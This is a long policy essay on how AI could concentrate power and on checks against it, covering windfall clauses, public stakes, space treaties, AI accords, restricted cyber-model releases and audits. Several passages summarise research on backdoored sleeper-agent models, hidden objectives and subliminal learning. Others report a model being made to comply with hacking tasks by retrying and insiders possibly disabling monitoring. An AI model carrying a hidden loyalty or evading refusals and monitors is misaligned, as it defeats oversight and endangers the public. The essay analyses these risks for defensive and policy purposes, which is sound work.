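AI companies could instead commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits they make from AI, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes. Signing is easiest while nobody knows which company will win, because most expect never to have to pay.

Suppose the clause takes half of a company's profits above 1% of the world's output, or about $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $6 trillion would donate $2.4 trillion and keep $3.6 trillion, about two thirds of what the American government collects in a year. The clause would make many people richer but still leave the company extremely powerful.

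A clause requiring the winner to donate part of its profits might make a race less intense, because it lowers the stakes no matter who receives the money. If the winner in the Tullock contest must donate 40 of its 100 and the loser gets nothing, the stakes are 60 and each side spends 15, the same as when the loser keeps 20. This works only for companies that compete mainly for money. The clause also takes effect only once the profits arrive, when the company may be strong enough to ignore its promise or may have moved the profits to a subsidiary that never signed.

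Anthropic announced a smaller scheme in October. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company will put 5% of its shares in a fund for public purposes if stockholders approve, and may add another 2% for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. Anthropic promises that the fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political donations, but the promise doesn't cover the rest of the company's money. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that about 20% of the shares would then serve public purposes, counting earlier commitments, and that Anthropic hasn't yet disclosed the baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold rise in value would allow five additions and bring the fund's stake to 15%, if the board agreed to each. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so the scheme gives away wealth but no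 control over the company.

Governments could also own part of the industry. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke describe Sam Altman's plan for six large AI companies to give the American government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Senator Sanders wants a 50% tax on AI companies' shares. Hill and Menke consider both too small to close the gap in public finances and would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion and contributes more to the Norwegian budget than oil does. A lasting fund would give citizens an income that didn't depend on work. If politicians couldn't take that income away, it would replace some of the bargaining power citizens might lose through automation.

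But a larger public stake also gives the government more power over companies and more reason to want them to dominate. An official deciding whether to block a merger will know that it would raise the value of the public's shares. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the government has bought or announced a stake, and quotes a warning that officials could use ownership for "partisan, moral, or philosophical agendas". Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), from the opposite political direction, calls public stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. Non-voting shares would reduce the government's control, but it would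 still gain from high profits.

### Dividing resources in space

A leading country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking most of the Sun's energy before its rivals could reach it. A treaty that limited each country's share might prevent this. If no country could use more than 40% of the energy, a leader with 90% of the world's output would lose its majority once the others had copied its technology.

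The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space. It sets no limit on how much sunlight their solar farms may collect, and countries disagree about whether it allows anyone to own extracted minerals. Since 2015, the United States has let its citizens own the resources they extract in space. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would put the Moon's resources under international management, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

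The law of the sea offers a more detailed model. A company that wants to mine the deep seabed must propose an area large enough for two mines, and an international authority then reserves half of it, partly for developing countries. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has reason to make the halves equally valuable. But the United States never joined this system, and in 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

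Governments agreed on the Outer Space Treaty two years before anyone landed on the Moon, when none of them had much to give up. They would also give up little by agreeing to a treaty on solar energy today. But any member can leave the 1967 treaty with a year's notice, and a country that had just gained an enormous lead would have the strongest reason to leave.

### Who restrains the enforcer

All these rules need an enforcer that is stronger than the strongest company or country. That enforcer could become the permanent winner itself, which is also Hanson's objection to a central power meant to stop any country from dominating the others.

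One answer is to do without a supreme enforcer. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, argue that constitutions can work only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that people able to break the rules do better by keeping them. In Przeworski's account, the threat of revolt gives them that incentive. The English barons who imposed Magna Carta on King John in 1215 wrote the threat into the text, which allowed 25 of them to seize his castles if he broke it. John got the pope to annul the charter within about ten weeks, and civil war followed.

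People can resist a ruler more easily if they all notice the same violation at the same time. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, say that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes and provide focal points, which are clear lines that help citizens act together. Cancelling an election crosses a clear line, but a gradual change in whom the army's AI systems obey is much harder to see. A law might therefore need to create a line, for example by requiring officials to publish the systems' instructions.

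Separated powers divide enforcement among several bodies. Suppose the strongest faction in a country controls 25% of its armed force. A single enforcer would need more than 25% to defeat it. Three enforcers with 15% each could defeat the faction together, but any one of them that abused its power would be weaker than the faction, and weaker than the other two enforcers combined. But two that conspired would have 30%, more than the faction, so the division protects people only while the three stay independent and no one party controls them all.

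Formally dividing power between branches may not be enough to preserve democracy. In Przeworski's data, democracies with a separately elected president had an expected lifespan of 21 years, compared with 72 years for parliamentary ones, where the legislature chooses the government. He thinks the most likely reason is that presidents rarely lose elections and usually leave only because of term limits. This suggests that voters' ability to remove a ruler may matter more, though presidential countries may also have differed in other ways.

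Courts can restrain an enforcer without becoming enforcers themselves, because judges command no soldiers and can act only when somebody brings a case. For the same reasons, courts are slow and depend on other people to obey their rulings. A ruler who appoints enough judges can turn a court into an ally, and a court that always defers to the government does nothing to lower the stakes of the contest for power.

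Federalism keeps some money, officials and police outside the central government's control. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) explains that the difficulty is to stop the centre from overwhelming the regions and to stop the regions from leaving shared work to one another. American states have recently acted as a second enforcer of competition law. The Legal 500 reports that a group of them challenged Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. after the Department of Justice declined to, and that a new California law against monopolies takes effect next year. But the states settled the Warner case without requiring any breakup, and a single state would struggle to restrain a company that the federal government wanted to protect.

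Sunset clauses end an enforcer's powers on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew them. This puts the burden of winning a vote on the enforcer rather than on its critics. Lawmakers often renew such powers anyway. Congress passed a foreign surveillance law with an expiry date in 2008, then extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A sunset clause also doesn't protect against an enforcer strong enough to ignore the date.

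None of these safeguards has a record that would justify relying on it for centuries. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of all democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within 16 years. At a constant failure rate, about 1.3% would last a century. But failure needn't be permanent. Przeworski, in the ECPS interview *Professor Przeworski*, points to Poland and Brazil as countries where voters reversed attempts to undermine democracy.

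### What current rules cover

AI laws mostly deal with accidents and misuse. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its code of practice lists four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act doesn't limit a developer's size, and it exempts systems used only for military purposes or national security. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law sets a limit on how much power one company or official may gain from AI that works exactly as its owner wants.

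The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The accord is not a law and creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

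The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* calls for companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", without specifying whose intentions count. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive would behave as he intended. An outside auditor might still discover the loyalty, but the accord doesn't call for such a check. It also has no rules on mergers, ownership, profits or the government's own use of AI.

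By early December Congress had passed nothing stronger. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's proposed safety law as "regulatory capture" because large developers could afford the fixed costs and small ones couldn't. The objection has some force. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that earned $20 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but some small models are dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

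OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something closer to a limit on what a winner can take. In a memo described by Axios, they argue for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. A leading developer that reached a limit would have to wait there, and its rivals could catch up. The leader would also gain the most from crossing the limit in secret, so inspectors would need to know about every large training run, including the government's.

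## Who gets access to the most capable AI

A developer that has to wait at a limit still decides who can use the models it has already built. Keeping its best model to itself gives it an advantage over everyone else, but letting everyone use the model also helps criminals and hostile governments. In 2026 developers faced this choice with models that are very good at finding flaws in software, because someone who finds a flaw can repair it or use it to break in.

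Suppose each organisation with access to the most capable model has a 1% chance per year of misusing it or letting it leak. The yearly chance of at least one such incident is 1% if one organisation has access, 39% if 50 do and 87% if 200 do. The chance is lowest with a single holder, but misuse by a single holder could be harder to counter. If one of 200 organisations misused the model, the other 199 could use the same model to defend themselves, whereas nobody would have a comparable model if the only holder turned it against everyone else.

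### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if Western developers merged. A single project wouldn't have to race against other Western companies. But regulators could also slow the race without a merger, and rivalry can improve safety, since competitors look for faults in one another's systems and want to appear more responsible. Pooling America's chips might lengthen its lead over China and give it more time for precautions. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips.

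The effect of merging AI projects on security is also unclear. If four companies each have an independent 10% chance per year of having a model stolen, there's a 34% chance that at least one of them does. A single project with the same defences would face a 10% risk, and it could probably spend more on security and get more help from the government. However, it would be a more tempting target. If stronger attacks raised its risk to 35%, merging would not have made theft less likely.

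Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best models or lose customers, while a single project could keep its best model for itself. The project would also work more closely with the government, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Its founders could require it to license its models to many sellers, but those in charge could later end the licensing.

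Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain. The conclusion relies partly on governments being able to regulate a race between several companies. Congress has still not passed a law to do this, so that part of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2024.

### Sharing access and publishing weights

A developer can share a model with some people without giving it to everyone. In its work on coups, Forethought recommends different rules for different abilities:

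- Few people should have AI that can develop weapons, but several government bodies should oversee it.
- People who protect critical systems should get AI with strong hacking skills before anyone else does.
- A developer's employees and outside auditors should have its best AI for AI research, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for them to detect.
- Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone, and otherwise at least to all political parties, so that no faction can outmanoeuvre the rest.

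Sharing access in this way leaves the developer in control. Users normally send their requests to computers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. A legislature using a company's model to investigate the president could lose access in the middle of the investigation.

Open weights remove this dependence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that no provider can change or withdraw an open-weight model that people run themselves. But nobody can undo the release either. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model where no one monitors them. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got it to comply just by trying again a few times. V4-Pro was also much cheaper than Anthropic's older Opus 4.5, at $0.28 per task compared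 with $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved.

| Arrangement | Danger that one actor dominates | Danger of attacks by others |
|---|---|---|
| One guarded project | Highest, because no outsider can match or properly inspect it | Low unless somebody steals the model |
| Several competing projects | Lower, if they stay close to one another | Higher, with more models to steal and more pressure to release early |
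| Access for several branches of government and outside bodies | Lower, if the developer can't cut them off | Grows with the number of users |
| Open weights | Low for the published model, but not for better ones | Highest, because nobody can withdraw the model |

Open weights are a weaker check on power than they seem, because the developer may have a better unpublished model and because running any model requires chips. A government with 100,000 chips can run 1,000 times as many copies of an open model as a citizens' group with 100.

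### The restricted releases of 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that such abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to prepare. It made the model available through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Over 40 other organisations got access.

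In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations for which an attack on their software could be catastrophic. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cites a Financial Times report that the new partners included NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the New York Stock Exchange.

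OpenAI admitted many more people at first. In April it extended its own programme to thousands of individual defenders whose identity it had verified, though only those approved for the top tier could use its specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. It was stricter with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It released Astra broadly two days later, with stronger safeguards against harmful hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also regards sales to defenders as a critical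 source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to approve more of them.

The American government showed in June that it could overrule a developer's decisions about access. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version for the general public with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. It believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The government later lifted the controls, but customers had lost models they relied on with almost no warning.

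### A precaution or a lasting advantage

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Some rivals came close sooner than that on The Last Ones, a test in which a model attacks a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* with a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

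| Model | Date | Who could use it | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | April | Selected organisations | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | The public, with safeguards | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Anyone, as an open-weight model | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still well behind the best American models, completing 17 steps on average compared with their 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at slightly over half a year. More recently, the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reported that an open DeepSeek model had completed 73% of tasks in tests by the company Vals,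 compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted model. That is a second-hand report of two tests, but it also suggests a gap of months.

Each restriction has therefore been temporary, but the advantage of having access may last. If open models take six months to match a restricted model and developers release a better restricted model every three months, approved users will always be six months ahead.

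The newest models can already do things that their predecessors couldn't. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a hardened network called Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. However, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the result doesn't prove that AI can break into any well-defended organisation.

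AISI ran this test with the models' safeguards turned off. Increasingly, the public and approved users have the same model but different permissions. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic measured the effect of permissions on another model, Opus 5.5, by giving it ten hacking tasks five times each. The public version's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. The model succeeded four times with permission for defensive work and 34 times with permission to simulate attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

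Approved users are unlikely to use their access to dominate anyone while there are hundreds of them, many competing with one another. The developers are in a stronger position because they get each model first and decide who qualifies for access. Anthropic now reviews applicants for its least restricted tier jointly with the American government, so a foreign electricity company may need approval from both to test its defences with the best tools. A six-month lead would also matter more if AI research sped up.

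### Safeguards against insiders

Limits on outside users don't restrain a developer's own executives, or officials who can demand a version without safeguards. Forethought wants auditors to search models for secret loyalties, with access to their internal workings, training data and training code.

The best evidence that audits can uncover a model's hidden aims comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to secretly try to please the systems that score AI models during training, even where those systems had odd preferences. Four teams who didn't know this aim investigated the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This supports Forethought's demand for full access. But the researchers had set up a fair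 test, whereas an executive hiding a model's loyalty could destroy the training data or choose lenient auditors.

Testing how a model behaves isn't enough alone to show that it's safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. An auditor who never told the models it was 2024 might have found nothing wrong.

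Forethought also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from its parameters, in several safe places. Any change to the parameters would change the code. This reliably detects tampering after an audit, but it can't reveal a loyalty the model already had.

Buying critical systems from several suppliers limits the harm from a loyalty that auditors miss, as in the earlier example of three agencies. It would also help a government keep working if one supplier's models suddenly became unavailable, as Anthropic's did in June. The suppliers' models need to be independent too. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model could acquire another model's fondness for owls by training on lists of numbers the other had written. This rarely happened unless both models had started from the same base model. A government should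 therefore check how its suppliers built their models. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because it didn't test whether one company's AI could catch another's in a real army or ministry.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose another safeguard in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes if their user told them to. Human employees may refuse such orders because they fear prison, but an AI system has no such fear unless somebody trains it to care about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore give AI agents legal duties of their own and have developers design them to refuse illegal orders, especially agents that work for the government.

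No government has shown that this legal and technical proposal works in practice. Illegal orders can be hard to recognise, and some steps towards a coup may be legal. A leader who controls the legislature could also change the law first. Even if AI systems refuse illegal orders, that may not be enough to stop a coup. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argues that a plotter might need to secretly control only 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Systems that defended the constitution by force would solve that problem, but would be very dangerous if they misjudged who was breaking the law.

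Developers have already published some rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even at Anthropic's request. It compares Claude to the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures used to require. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream models but not some specialised ones. The OpenAI Model Spec also rules out using OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance.

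A published rule lets outsiders notice when a model breaks it, but doesn't ensure that the model obeys. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI has monitoring systems to catch some of these attempts, but insiders might be able to turn the systems off. A coup could also be harder to recognise than a cyberattack, because a plotter could divide the work into many requests that each looked like ordinary politics. Forethought therefore wants several people to review long-term records of how insiders use AI.

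### Defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for escaping the dilemma by speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. For example, vaccines and air filters protect people from engineered diseases, and mathematical proofs can show that a program lacks certain kinds of flaws. People can share most of these widely without helping attackers much. Buterin also thinks that where defence is easy, small communities can stay independent without a powerful protector, as Switzerland did with the help of its mountains. If he's right, the world would have less need for the central authority that Bostrom considers.

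Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity often use the same tools. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and the best way to show that the flaw matters is often to write a working attack. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a problem but hopes that Glasswing will lead to a "permanent advantage for defenders".

That hope has some basis, because a defender who repairs a flaw removes it for every later attacker. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and defenders use a restricted model to find and repair 990. When criminals get the same model, most of the flaws it can find will already be repaired. But if they get a better model with a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one. The defenders' advantage lasts only if they keep getting better models first, or if they can eventually repair or replace everything.

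Defenders also have to repair the flaws in time. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic considers checking and repairing them the main bottleneck. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't published how many the partners have repaired. Hospitals and small firms that can't update their systems quickly may become less safe, because attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was.

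In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin accepted that defensive technologies might come too late if superintelligent AI arrived within a few years. As a last resort, he suggested building large AI chips so that they need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. The bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. This would give defensive technologies more time to develop, but whoever controlled the approvals would have a great deal of power.

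Strong defences can also protect dictators. Software without flaws, for example, would secure a surveillance system as well as a hospital's records. Buterin therefore favours technologies that are decentralised and democratic as well as defensive. Encrypted messaging helps citizens organise against a government, while a missile shield mainly protects whoever controls it.
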